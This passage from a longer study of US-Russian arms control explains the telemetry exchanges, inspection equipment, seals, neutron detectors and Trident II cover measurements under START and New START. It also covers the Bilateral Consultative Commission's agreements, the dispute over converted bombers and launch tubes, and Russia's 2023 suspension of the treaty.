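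The agreement would expire with START, possibly before either side had paid its bills. The American and Russian representatives to the JCIC, Jerry Taylor and Sergey Koshelev, therefore exchanged separate letters on settling the Votkinsk accounts. The letters took effect when the treaty ended and remained in force until both governments had paid what they owed.

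## Agreeing the exchange of missile telemetry under START and New START

At Votkinsk the United States examined Russian missiles with its own instruments, but in the telemetry exchange each side had to rely on recordings that the other had made in its own format. Much of what the JCIC and later the BCC agreed about telemetry concerned making those recordings readable.

The telemetry from a test flight includes the missile's acceleration, its temperature and the times its stages separate. Receivers on land or at sea pick up the signal, and engineers use the data to judge how the missile performed.

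### Why START needed the data and New START did not

START's limits depended on properties that satellites could not photograph. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet dated the day New START was signed, lists three: throw-weight, the number of reentry vehicles released and acceleration. These are connected, since a given engine accelerates a heavy load more slowly than a light one. Throw-weight and the number of reentry vehicles tested could affect how many warheads START counted on a new type of missile.

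The parties exchanged tapes from every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM. The United States Department of State's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, in its 2002 revision, required the tapes within 65 days of the flight. The parties also exchanged "interpretive data" explaining how the missile's measurements were arranged, and a profile of its acceleration, normally accurate to within a tenth of a meter per second squared. Apart from former and retired types, a party could use encryption on only one type of missile and in at most two flights a year. In those flights, it could encrypt only data about the front section after separation.

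New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, which inspectors could check at the base. It did not limit throw-weight or the development of new types, so neither side needed to analyze test flights to check the other's compliance. The two governments kept a smaller exchange to promote openness. They agreed to share recordings from an equal number of launches each year, up to five per side.

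### The letters of November 1991

A telemetry tape is of little use without a machine to play it and knowledge of how the data are arranged. On November 26, 1991, Gennadiy Shabannikov, the Soviet representative to the JCIC, sent his American counterpart, Steven Steiner, a proposal for demonstrating the tapes and playback equipment. Steiner accepted by letter the same day, and the two letters formed a binding agreement.

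Under the United States Department of State's *Telemetric Playback Demonstration* (1991), each side had to show every type of tape it planned to hand over. A tape of broadcast data had to hold either a real recording of a flight from launch to impact or one with all the characteristic features of such a recording. The demonstrating side had to play each type of tape on its playback equipment, explain the recording formats, and answer every question about playing the tapes. It also had to supply an example of the interpretive data and an acceleration profile. The other side could send up to 17 observers, who kept the tapes.

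The demonstration had to let the observers "fully understand" the technical requirements for playback. Any remaining questions went to the JCIC. The observing side could also ask for the equipment, and the JCIC would settle delivery and payment.

The demonstrations almost certainly missed their deadline. START required them within 120 days of signature, by November 28. The letters came two days before that, and each side had to name its observers at least three days in advance. The delay probably did little harm, because START did not take effect for another three years.

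By May 2002 the JCIC had changed the main text of the telemetry protocol through six numbered agreements. Agreement 6 dealt with equipment acquired after the first demonstrations. The United States Department of State's *Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol* obliged the United States and Russia to provide each other with playback equipment, listed by quantity, make and model. Agreement 18 added training, maintenance and spare parts. Agreement 41 gave a party 45 days instead of 30 to explain or replace a defective tape.

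### What a demonstration had to show in 2012

New START required the first demonstrations within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force. For later ones, Agreement 1 of the Bilateral Consultative Commission required the side providing the data to do the following:

1. Describe how it converted the signal from reception to recording, or supply data that would let the other side recover the form in which the measurements left the missile.
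2. Show each type of recording medium, holding a real recording or a realistic example.
3. Explain the recording methods and formats.
4. Run all the playback equipment with all the media, so that the observers could see from a display or indicator that it worked.
5. Answer questions about playback.
6. Supply a sample summary and sample interpretive data for the recordings shown.

The observers took the recordings and samples home. The new procedure improved on the 1991 one in one respect, because the samples now had to relate to the tapes in the demonstration, so the receiving side could test the explanation against the recording. But the overall standard was looser, since observers now only had to be able to "get an idea of" the equipment and technical requirements.

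New START's telemetry annex, published alongside the documents of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, also specified when a change required another demonstration. One was necessary if a new medium, format or encoding method meant that the other side would need different or modified playback equipment. For smaller changes, it was enough to provide a written description and a test recording for the other side to try out, at least 60 days before the start of the year in which the new recordings would arrive. If the receiving side found the description insufficient, it could request a demonstration. START had required just a written description when only the format changed.

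### Where the recording could stop

Under the annex, the exchange could not begin until the BCC had agreed how much of each flight the recordings would cover. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* notes that the parties could choose all or part of what the missile broadcast, excluding data originating in reentry vehicles or other objects it carried toward space. They chose only part of it in Agreement 2, signed on the same day as Agreement 1.

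The recording had to start when the first-stage motor ignited. It could stop once the missile had finished issuing the command to separate its "self-contained dispensing mechanism" from the final stage. This mechanism carries the reentry vehicles and releases them one by one. If the missile was carrying other objects into the upper atmosphere or space, the recording could stop at the command to separate the first of them. If the missile went out of control before then, the recording had to continue for one more second, unless the signal disappeared sooner.

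The cut-off therefore came before the mechanism released any reentry vehicles. START's data had covered those releases and the mechanism's acceleration, but New START's recordings left out this part of the flight, which would have shown most directly how many reentry vehicles a missile could deliver.

The accompanying explanations were also less detailed in places. START required the names of the measurements needed to work out acceleration and separation times, with the factors for converting them into physical values. New START required a designator for each data element, which, according to the American analysis, was "not necessarily a name or description". Agreement 2 made an exception for the separation command, requiring each side to name the relevant data elements and say where they were, presumably so that the other could check that the recording ran to the agreed point.

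New START was stricter in other ways. The provider had to supply complete interpretive data for each launch and could not refer to an earlier set. The receiving side had 180 days to report that the data were inadequate, and the provider then had 60 days to explain or correct them.

### Buying the other side's player

The annex already gave each side the right to buy playback equipment that the other had demonstrated. Agreement 3, of September 2012, specified the equipment. Russia offered the RS120/E5, made by a research center at St. Petersburg Electro-Technology University. The United States offered the DRS8200X, made by Wideband Systems of Silver Spring, Maryland, and listed its keyboard, mouse and two cables. Each device came with software and manuals, in Russian for the Russian device and English for the American one.

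The annex required the seller to deliver a machine within 120 days of the buyer's acceptance and spare parts within 90, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. If the same component failed twice or more, the buyer could ask for an analysis of the likely cause. The buyer could also send up to 14 people for training in the seller's country. It paid for the equipment and travel, but the training materials were free.

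The government that provided the data still supplied the machine to play it, but another provision gave the receiving side some protection against altered recordings. Before any launch whose telemetry it might later share, a party had to announce the frequencies and modulation methods of the broadcast, and it could not encrypt that telemetry or otherwise block access to it. The other side could pick up the signal with its own receivers and compare it with the recording months later.

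### Eight decisions, one launch each

Early each year, the BCC discussed the previous year's launches and agreed how many to share. Each country then chose which of its own launches to share, and both handed over their recordings simultaneously within 60 days of the decision. John M. Ordway and Vladimir L. Leontyev were the commissioners for the first decision (Bilateral Consultative Commission, 2012), which covered only launches after February 5, 2011, when New START took effect.

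The dates below come from the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, which it issued each year in nearly the same words.

| Date of decision | Day of the year | Deadline for discussion | Launches per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2012 | 38 | Day 65 | 1 |
| February 19, 2013 | 50 | Day 65 | 1 |
| February 28, 2014 | 59 | Day 65 | 1 |
| February 20, 2015 | 51 | Day 65 | 1 |
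| April 19, 2016 | 110 | Day 120 | 1 |
| April 11, 2017 | 101 | Day 120 | 1 |
| April 19, 2018 | 109 | Day 120 | 1 |
| April 11, 2019 | 101 | Day 120 | 1 |

Agreement 6 extended the deadline in October 2015 but includes no reason for the change. The delegations had met the earlier deadline every year, with six days to spare in 2014. After the extension, the decisions came about eight weeks later than before. In 2012, 2014 and 2017 the commissioners signed other agreements on the same day as the yearly decision, so the date of that decision probably depended on when the commission met. The simplest explanation for the extension is that the two governments wanted to hold the first session of the year in spring.

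The change delayed the exchange by about two months. The recordings were due by April 21 after the 2015 decision, but not until June 18 after the 2016 decision. By then, a test flight from early January 2015 would have been about 17 months old. Under START, the tapes had arrived within 65 days of each flight. The two-month delay did not matter much, however, because the data did not verify any limit.

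### Whether one launch was too few

In the week of the first decision, The Daily Signal, a publication associated with the conservative Heritage Foundation, criticized the low number and accused American negotiators of giving in to Russian demands and setting a bad precedent. It predicted that Russia would share data from its aging missiles while encrypting data from tests of new ones, and that American knowledge of Russian forces would decline. It also argued that telemetry would help the United States judge how many extra warheads Russia could load if it left the treaty.

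The prediction about the precedent was right, at least through 2019. The text also supported the concern about encryption, because it allowed a party to use any method to hide data from a launch it did not intend to share. Once both sides expected to exchange data on one launch a year, each could leave a single test readable and encrypt the rest. A low number of exchanges therefore also reduced the data each country could collect with its own receivers.

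But exchanging telemetry on more launches would not have solved all of these problems. With five launches a year, Russia could still have chosen which five, and every recording could still have stopped before the missile released its reentry vehicles. For estimating how many warheads a missile could carry, the cut-off in Agreement 2 was arguably a greater loss than exchanging data on one launch a year instead of five.

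Supporters of the treaty judged the exchange by whether monitoring compliance required it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that START's reasons for exchanging telemetry no longer existed, and quoted Defense Secretary Robert Gates as saying "we don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty." This rebuts any claim that the small exchange made New START unverifiable, but not the complaint about lost knowledge of Russian missiles, which the critics wanted for reasons beyond compliance. The Center had also praised an exchange of telemetry from up to five launches as a "nice win" for transparency, but the practice of sharing it from only one provided much less transparency.

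The need for consensus may have pushed the number of launches down, because the rules favored whichever side wanted less. The treaty set a maximum of five but no minimum, and it provided for exchange only "by mutual agreement", so either government could hold the number at one launch per side, the smallest possible exchange, by refusing to go higher. The same terms applied until Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

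However, the published decisions do not show whether that happened, because they record only the result and the BCC's discussions were confidential. The eight documents would look the same whether Washington asked for five every year and Moscow refused, or neither government wanted to reveal more about its own missiles. The Daily Signal blamed Russian demands but offered no evidence of what either delegation had proposed. Since the data were not used to verify any limit, an American delegation that wanted more had little reason to give up anything important to get it.

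## Measuring devices, seals and radiation detectors under New START

New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, so inspectors chose a missile and checked how many it carried, while the host tried to show them as little of the weapon as possible. Between 2012 and 2017 the BCC signed three agreements that changed the equipment for this work, one each on seals, a measuring device and radiation detectors.

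### Counting what is under the covers

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* let the host cover the reentry vehicles before inspectors saw them. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look at the missile's front section from no more than five meters away and count the covered shapes. The front section could also hold decoys or ballast. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, these did not count as warheads if the missile carried at least one nuclear reentry vehicle. Inspectors could ask the host to show that such an object was non-nuclear. The host could do this with a neutron detector, because the plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons.

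The inspecting Party supplied the detectors unless the BCC had agreed that the host could use its own. For an object removed from the missile, the host's escorts ran the test while the inspectors watched:

1. The escorts measured the background radiation twice, at least 50 meters from the front section, and averaged the two counts.
2. They added four times the square root of that average and rounded up. The result was the comparison number.
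3. They placed the detector between seven centimeters and two meters from a point on the object that the inspectors had chosen, took two readings and averaged them, again rounding up.
4. If the average was no higher than the comparison number, both sides accepted the object as non-nuclear.

Suppose the background averages 100 counts. Its square root is 10, so the comparison number is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. Readings of 128 and 145 beside the object average 136.5, which rounds up to 137. This is below 140, so the object passes.

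Such counts vary at random by roughly the square root of their average, so a harmless object would very rarely exceed the comparison number. But the margin grows with the background, so a high background could hide a weak source. The escorts therefore had to find another place if the background averaged more than 450 counts, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. A reading above the comparison number did not prove that the object was a warhead, and the annex required the inspectors only to record the reading. The host also had reason to want reliable detectors, since it needed a low reading to support its declaration.

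### Three ways to replace an instrument

The annex listed the equipment a team could bring, including two magnetic compasses and ten flashlights. The inspecting Party could replace a listed item only with the host's agreement, and the procedure depended on how much the new item differed from the old one.

| New item compared with the listed one | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Identical | Name the manufacturer and model, if known, when announcing the inspection |
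| Purpose and characteristics correspond | Agree on the item through diplomatic channels before delivery |
| Purpose or characteristics differ | Agree on its use in the BCC |

The annex does not define "correspond", so a host that objected to a new device could presumably insist on taking it to the BCC. The host could also impound at the point of entry any item it thought could perform functions unconnected with inspection. The item stayed in storage until the team took it home. As at Votkinsk, inspectors could not use a disputed instrument while the two governments settled the question, in the BCC or by other means.

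Aircraft were easier to approve than instruments. Each Party listed its types of inspection airplane when the treaty took effect, and a type counted as agreed unless the other Party objected within ten days. The annex had no such rule for instruments, so a new detector was not accepted automatically if the host failed to object.

For Russian detectors, the annex also specified the software. A search mode had to show how far the neutron count exceeded the background, and a timer mode had to count neutrons over a period the operator chose. The annex's equipment rules included no separate procedure for updating this software. A new version would presumably have fallen under the same three procedures as a new device, depending on how much it changed.

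### Seals on the detector containers

Each side could keep up to three sets of its detectors at each relevant point of entry in the other country. Inspectors therefore didn't have to bring a full set every time, but between visits the detectors stayed in the country whose weapons they would be used to check. The annex already provided for tamper-proof containers. In Agreement 4, of September 21, 2012, the Bilateral Consultative Commission gave the inspecting Party the right to bring equipment for sealing those containers and later checking whether anyone had disturbed the seals.

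The approval procedure works like this:

1. The inspecting Party sends a notification with the manufacturer and model of each item.
2. The host has 30 days to consent, or to refuse and explain why.
3. Once the host has consented, the team brings the equipment to the point of entry, where the host can examine it.
4. Inspectors use it there with an escort present. They cannot take it to the inspection site.
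5. The same team takes the equipment home.

The equipment must be commercially available, and both countries must be able to acquire it at the time the host consents. Agreement 4 does not explain this condition, but it was probably meant to let the host buy the same model and check it for hidden functions. The host could also use its copy to practice defeating the seal. That risk to the inspecting Party was probably tolerable, because the seals protected only detectors, which inspectors would test again before using.

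In Agreement 4, the BCC set the conditions that a device must meet but did not name a product. If the inspecting Party wants a different model, it sends another notification and the host has another 30 days to answer. The commission therefore did not have to revise the text whenever a manufacturer discontinued a model.

The host could still refuse every model, as long as it gave reasons. Agreement 4 also does not treat silence as consent, unlike the JCIC's rule for absent governments. Without consent, the inspecting Party would have to rely on the tape and other seals already on the annex's list.

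If a seal showed tampering, the team leader had to give the escort the data before leaving the country and attach a copy to the inspection report. The inspection could still go ahead, because under the annex a team that found all the stored containers disturbed could use another set of detectors it had brought. The two governments could argue later, in the BCC or elsewhere, about who had opened the containers.

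### The covers on Trident II

A cover that hides a warhead's design might also hide an extra warhead. START attributed eight warheads to each Trident II, an American submarine missile, and Russia questioned whether its inspectors could confirm that number. Citing Russian press accounts from that August, the Arms Control Association (1998) reported that Moscow had accused the United States of refusing complete inspections of the missiles' loads. An American official replied that the United States believed it was complying with the treaty. The JCIC was still discussing the complaints at the time. The report does not mention covers, but it describes the same basic concern that the commission later addressed by checking a cover's position.

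On February 7–9, 2005, the United States demonstrated a measuring device at its submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia. That November, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) set out how to use it. Base personnel would measure the distance from the top of the hard cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. The benchmark was 23 centimeters for the missile's type A configuration and 24 for type B. A cover sitting higher or lower than it had at Kings Bay would give a different distance and might leave room for something the inspectors could not see.

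Two pairs of inspectors each watched one measurement. The inspectors averaged the readings only if each was within three centimeters of the benchmark. If the result was acceptable, they put an asterisk instead of a number in the column for what they had confirmed, with a note that the measurement had "indirectly confirmed" that the missile carried no more than eight reentry vehicles. The confirmation was indirect because the device measured the position of the cover and could not detect what was underneath.

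The arrangement for Russian missiles was more elaborate. In February 2006 Russia demonstrated the cover for its SS-25, and the two sides recorded four of its dimensions, including a length of 229 centimeters. Under the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007), inspectors would measure each dimension twice, and the average had to be within five percent of the recorded figure. They would also seal a cable threaded through the cover's rear frame, so that nobody could take the frame apart. They would seal a cord as well, which stayed visible while they viewed the missile.

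This statement also provided for a trial, which let the United States test the procedure on a deployed missile before committing itself. The procedure would enter into force 30 days after the first inspection that used it, unless the United States raised a problem through diplomatic channels during that time. The problem had to be one that had kept the inspectors from confirming the warhead count, and that they had recorded but failed to resolve on site. The Trident II statement contained no such trial, although Russian inspectors had already seen the device in use at Kings Bay.

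START's procedures for covers expired with the treaty in 2009. New START required a side to demonstrate any hard or partly hard cover the first time it used one, but did not include the Trident II measurement. The BCC restored the measurement in Agreement 5, signed on February 28, 2014, nine years after the earlier demonstration. It required the United States to use the device whenever Russian inspectors checked the reentry vehicles on a deployed Trident II.

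The whole team could first examine the device and satisfy itself that it was equivalent to the one from 2005. The last group of inspectors to view the missile then watched American personnel install the device and take two measurements. The inspectors read the results and calculated the average, which had to meet this condition:

|average of the two readings − benchmark| ≤ 3 cm

Suppose the readings for a type A missile are 19.4 and 24.0 centimeters. Their average is 21.7, which is 1.3 centimeters below the benchmark of 23, so the cover passes. It would have failed under the 2005 procedure, because the first reading alone is 3.6 centimeters below the benchmark.

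The looser rule should rarely matter, because two consecutive readings should be close. But if they differ by several centimeters, someone may have installed the device badly, and averaging could hide the mistake.

Agreement 5 also left out the asterisk and the conclusion about eight reentry vehicles. Under New START, inspectors had to check the number the host had declared for that particular missile, which could be lower than eight. The measurement confirmed only that the cover was in the same position as in 2005, and the inspectors then had to count the shapes underneath themselves.

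Agreement 5 does not describe the device, so inspectors had to compare it with one that their colleagues had seen years before, presumably using records from the demonstration. The only consequence the agreement sets for a failed measurement is an entry in the inspection report.

### New neutron detectors

The American neutron detectors dated from the late 1980s. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had designed them to distinguish missiles that the INF Treaty banned from those it allowed. The United States later used them under START and New START. Eventually staff had to call retired suppliers to ask whether they still had spare parts.

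Sandia spent five years developing a replacement, according to the *DNN Sentinel* (2018), a publication of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which funded the work. The new set weighed 120 pounds instead of 200, and inspectors needed to check it with a radioactive source only once at each site rather than before every measurement. The laboratory ran about 1,000 tests on the hardware, and American inspectors rolled a detector in its case down a steep hill to see whether it still gave accurate results.

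The treaty's equipment list was too specific to cover the new detectors. It described the detectors as a helium-3 system custom-built by Sandia, with modified Eberline ESP-2 counters. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had added almost the same description to START's list through its Agreement 24. The new detectors also used helium-3 and did the same job, so the United States could perhaps have argued that they corresponded to the old ones and needed only an exchange through diplomatic channels. Instead, the two governments rewrote the list in the BCC's Agreement 7, signed on April 11, 2017.

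The new entry lists two neutron detectors with a counting time of 5 to 150 seconds, and two electronic counters. It names no manufacturer, model or detection technology, which should have made the next American replacement easier. Its wording matches the existing entry for Russian detectors, but the Russian entry came with minimum technical requirements for sensitivity, battery life and size. The American entry had none, so it could cover a wide range of devices.

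Agreement 7 compensated for this by limiting what the detectors could measure. If an examination, a check or actual use showed that a detector could measure any radiation other than neutrons, the two sides had to declare it inoperable, and it had to leave the country. This applied even if the detector worked perfectly and the inspectors did not intend to use the extra function.

The agreement does not explain the rule, but a possible reason is the difference between what neutron and gamma-ray detectors measure. A neutron count is a single number, which is enough to show that an object is not a warhead. Gamma rays have energies characteristic of the material that emits them, so a detector that recorded those energies near a missile could reveal something about the composition of its warheads. The Soviets had similarly worried about how much CargoScan's X-ray images might show. As long as the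 list named one familiar device, the host knew what that device could measure, but it could not be sure what a detector allowed under a general entry would measure.

The other new rules controlled the detectors while they were in the host country:

- **Seals.** Each side could put its own seals on every carrying case. Both had to be present when anyone removed them.
- **Damaged seals.** If a seal broke or went missing during the journey or at the site, the two team leaders decided whether inspectors could still use the detectors in that case. Either side could request another check of the equipment, at a place the host selected.
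- **Maintenance.** The inspecting Party could service its detectors only at the point of entry and with the host watching. It could also change or recharge batteries at the inspection site before checking that the detectors worked.
- **Repair.** The inspecting Party had to take a broken detector out of the country to repair it.
- **Other equipment.** Anything outside the agreed set stayed at the point of entry.

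The host needed seals to be sure that nobody had added a component after its experts examined the detector, while the inspecting Party needed them to be sure that the host had not altered the detector to miss neutrons. With two sets of seals, neither had to trust the other to look after the case. The ban on repairs in the host country also protected the host, since a repair would have given technicians a chance to install something new.

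Under the new text, the United States still needed Russia's approval before using the new detectors. The annex required it to first provide one item of each model, except the radioactive source, for purchase or examination. Russia then had 30 days to decide whether to allow the detectors, and the United States could not bring any to a Russian point of entry until Russia approved them. Sandia confirms that Russia examined the equipment for 30 days, and NNSA dates the final approval to May 2017 and the first use in Russia to July. The examination therefore probably followed the signing of Agreement 7, about three months before the first use. Sandia also mentions earlier "lengthy discussions" with Russia but does not date them, so it is unclear how long the whole approval process took.

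### Joint statements and a sign beside a hatch

The BCC used joint and plenary statements to handle smaller questions about inspections. It adopted the first two joint statements on April 8, 2011, nine weeks after New START took effect.

Under the treaty, an inspection team had four hours after reaching the point of entry to name the site it wanted to inspect. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Joint Statement Number 1* (2011) specified that the four hours began when the team reached the airport room where the host examined the team's equipment. If a team returned to the point of entry before a second inspection, the four hours began when it arrived at a place the host had chosen there. The starting time mattered because the host had to stop certain movements at the base within an hour of the deadline for naming the site.

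The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Joint Statement Number 2* (2011) restricted photography. The annex let inspectors ask the host to photograph an object or building if they had an unresolved question about it. Under the joint statement, they "should not" request photographs while checking reentry vehicles on missiles or inspecting deployed heavy bombers. The restriction protected the most sensitive parts of an inspection but removed a form of evidence that the annex's general wording seemed to allow. The commission used a formal agreement for a less significant change, the later deadline for discussing telemetry.

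Every missile had a unique identifier, and the host had to display a copy at the launcher for inspectors to read. The annex allowed the copy to be on the launcher "or near it" for land-based missiles, but required it to be "directly on" the launcher for submarine missiles. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (November 2013) departed further from the treaty's wording by accepting a sign on a stand or cone beside the launcher's hatch. If the host put a temporary structure over the launcher for the inspection, the identifier also had to be visible inside the structure.

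This was a sensible solution, and inspectors lost no information. Still, "directly on" now meant "next to", and the two delegations had made the change without amending the annex. They may have felt able to do so because neither side gained an advantage.

### When the treaty's text had to change

The BCC made Agreements 3 to 5 under its power to add measures, in Part Six of the Protocol, and Agreements 6 to 8 under its power to change the Protocol, in Article XV of the treaty. Its first two agreements, on telemetry, cite neither of these general powers because the treaty had left those subjects for the commission to settle.

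Agreement 8, of October 24, 2017, temporarily changed the reporting dates. Each side normally reported updated data on its forces for six-month periods, one of which would have ended on February 28, 2018. The agreement ended that period on February 5, the deadline for both countries to meet New START's limits, and began the next one the following day. This gave each side figures for the deadline itself. The agreement expired once both sides had sent their second set of data. The other seven agreements were to last as long as the treaty, so they continued without new signatures when the two governments extended New START for five years in February 2021, an extension the Congressional Research Service records.

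The commission appears to have used Article XV whenever the existing text would otherwise have required something different. The old text set an earlier deadline for the telemetry discussion, described a different detector and fixed other reporting dates. The United States could measure a Trident II cover, and inspectors could seal a container, without contradicting any existing provision, which would explain why the commission used Part Six for those procedures. The choice did not depend on whether the commission was adding rules or replacing them, since Agreement 7 rewrote two entries in a list and added procedures on seals and maintenance, all under Article XV. The 2013 statement on identifiers is the exception, because the commission treated it as an interpretation and used neither power.

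Under the Senate's consultation rule, the choice of power determined whether the president had to consult senior senators before a BCC meeting. Oddly, the president had to consult them before a meeting on container seals, but not before one on rewriting the treaty's list of radiation detectors.

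## How New START's commission stopped working

The BCC agreed on seals, detectors and covers, where both governments wanted inspections to run smoothly. It had more difficulty with Russia's complaint that the United States had stopped counting some launchers and bombers without making them permanently unable to carry nuclear weapons. That dispute lasted for years, but the two governments extended the treaty anyway. The commission stopped meeting only after the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

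### Launchers and bombers that no longer counted

Under New START, a launcher or bomber stopped counting toward the treaty's limits once its owner had eliminated it or converted it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes the rules for this as "far less demanding" than those in START, and they gave each side more freedom in how it met the limits.

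The United States used that freedom to reach its treaty limits by February 2018. The Air Force modified 41 B-52H bombers, and the Navy closed four of the Trident II launch tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, 56 in all, according to *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*, an article on the defense news site TWZ. The work on each bomber was modest. Technicians removed a switch needed to enable nuclear weapons, along with the switch's connection box, fitted a plate to block a replacement, took out cable connectors and capped the wires. On the submarines, they removed some components and sealed each tube with a steel plate. Russian inspectors saw the first converted bomber by the end of 2015 and examined converted tubes on the USS West Virginia.

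Russia objected publicly in February 2018, and again that December in an unsigned letter to American lawmakers. It argued that the United States could quickly put the missing parts back, and that Russia had little chance of confirming that the other 40 bombers had the same modifications. It also doubted that four silos used for training missile crews were really incapable of launching a missile. It wanted the United States to count all of these:

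41 bombers + 56 launch tubes + 4 silos = 101

In March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed. By Russia's method of counting, it would have had 901. Washington could not simply accept that method without admitting that it had exceeded one of the treaty's central limits.

The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that regular inspections let Russia check that the modifications were still in place. TWZ notes some debate over whether the conversions met a separate requirement that they not be "ambiguous". The treaty text probably supported the American position on irreversibility, but Russia had a reasonable practical concern. It would have helped to have a test like the one in the SCC's 1974 rules for dismantling offensive missile launchers, under which putting a launcher back into service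 could not be substantially quicker than building a new one. A bomber that needs only a switch, a box and some wiring to reverse its conversion would presumably fail that test. New START's negotiators had chosen easier rules, so each side had to keep checking the other's conversions.

The United States offered to give Russia a written, cabinet-level declaration that it did not intend to restore the bombers, and to let Russian officials look more closely at the steel plates on the launch tubes. Russia called the offers "a step in the right direction" but insufficient, and asked for "additional measures" to verify the conversions. The BCC could have created a procedure for rechecking converted bombers or tubes under its power to add measures, but none of the eight agreements it signed between 2012 and 2017 deals with the subject. Its discussions were confidential, but Russia's decision to write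 to members of Congress suggests that it had not received an acceptable answer through the usual channels.

The United States had complaints too. It asked whether launchers for testing prototype missiles could also fire operational ones, wanted to inspect a silo-based version of Russia's RS-24 missile, and questioned whether an upgraded Backfire bomber had become a strategic weapon. In a larger disagreement over new Russian weapons, Russia argued in the letter that the treaty did not cover the Avangard glide vehicle, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile or the Poseidon underwater drone. TWZ found this argument technically sound for Burevestnik and Poseidon but weaker for Avangard, which rides on a converted ICBM booster. The BCC could not have settled the question without Russia's agreement.

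Russia warned in the letter that the unresolved problems might prevent an extension of the treaty in 2021. The two governments extended it anyway, so both must have considered the conversion dispute tolerable at that point.

### The halt to inspections

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of the pandemic. By then they had been using the inspection rules heavily. A review of the dispute published for the American Society of International Law, *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), quotes the State Department's totals as of February 1, 2023:

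- 328 on-site inspections
- 25,449 notifications
- 42 of the twice-yearly data exchanges
- 19 meetings of the BCC

Each country could make 18 inspections a year, so together they could make at most 324 in the treaty's first nine years. All 328 inspections took place before the halt, which came weeks into the tenth year, so the two countries must have used nearly all of their allowance.

The halt also weakened the American position on conversions. Washington had told Russia to rely on regular inspections, and now there were none.

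The BCC last met in 2021, and that year the two sides began discussing how to resume inspections. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off a separate "strategic stability dialogue" on future arms control, which had met three times under Joe Biden. New START did not require that dialogue, and the United States continued to treat the BCC as a channel for problems with the existing treaty.

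In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on August 8 it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Within a day, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection. It said that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States, so only one side could inspect. The State Department replied that its sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspections (Bugos, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, Arms Control Association, 2022). The department later said that it had given Russian inspectors all the visas and transportation they needed.

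The two governments also disagreed about the legal basis for the exemption. New START's Protocol allowed temporary exemptions, but the United States argued that these applied when conditions at a particular facility made an inspection difficult, and that Russia had not named any such conditions. This objection is persuasive, because otherwise a party could use a clause meant for closing one site temporarily to cancel every inspection. But it doesn't resolve the Russian complaint about equal access. If Russian teams really could not reach the United States in August 2022, resuming inspections would have given the Americans information that Russia could not get in return.

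### The session in Cairo

The two sides scheduled a BCC session in Cairo for November 29 to December 6, 2022, to discuss the halt to inspections and other subjects. It would have been the commission's first meeting since 2021, according to the *Statement on the Postponement of the Meeting* by IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg.

On November 28, a day before the session was due to open, Russia told the United States that it was unilaterally postponing the meeting. (The review for the American Society of International Law puts the notice at four days.) *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, gave technical reasons, including Russia's claim that the United States was not fully implementing the treaty, and political ones, including the war in Ukraine. "This is not a cancellation, but a postponement," he said.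 Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova blamed the "extremely negative situation in Russian-American relations" and held Washington responsible for it.

The United States asked for a new date, but Russia refused to set one. The technical reasons are therefore hard to accept as a full explanation. The BCC existed to discuss complaints about implementation, so a government with such complaints would normally have wanted the session to go ahead.

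### From non-compliance to suspension

In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating New START because it was refusing inspections and had failed to convene the BCC in time. The Protocol required a session within 45 days of the date a party had proposed. The department said nothing in the treaty excused a failure to meet for the reasons Russia had given. On February 1 its spokesperson said Russia could remedy the violations by letting inspectors in and attending a session.

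Russia rejected the finding and accused the United States of committing its own violations and waging a "total hybrid war" against Russia. The Russian Foreign Ministry still professed an "unwavering commitment" to the treaty. Two weeks later, on February 21, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation but not withdrawing.

The Foreign Ministry gave several grounds:

- **American hostility.** It said that Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and undermining its security, contrary to the principles in the treaty's preamble, and that this amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances.
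- **The numerical limits.** It accused the United States of substantially violating them. This was almost certainly the old complaint about converted launchers and bombers, because the American totals complied with the treaty unless one added those weapons back.
- **Verification.** It repeated that American restrictions had impaired inspections.

Russia's foreign ministry concluded that the United States was in "material breach". International law allows states to suspend a treaty over a sufficiently serious breach, and the United States had considered making the same argument about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The State Department answered that the United States had not breached the treaty, that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound by its obligations. No court or arbitrator had the authority to settle the dispute.

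Russia said it would respect the numerical limits and continue giving notice of missile launches, but it stopped providing the other notifications and the regular data on its forces. The United States responded with what it called proportionate and reversible countermeasures. In March it withheld its own twice-yearly data, although it voluntarily published overall totals in May. In June it also stopped the day-to-day notifications. Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, said Russia should not receive benefits from a treaty it refused to follow.

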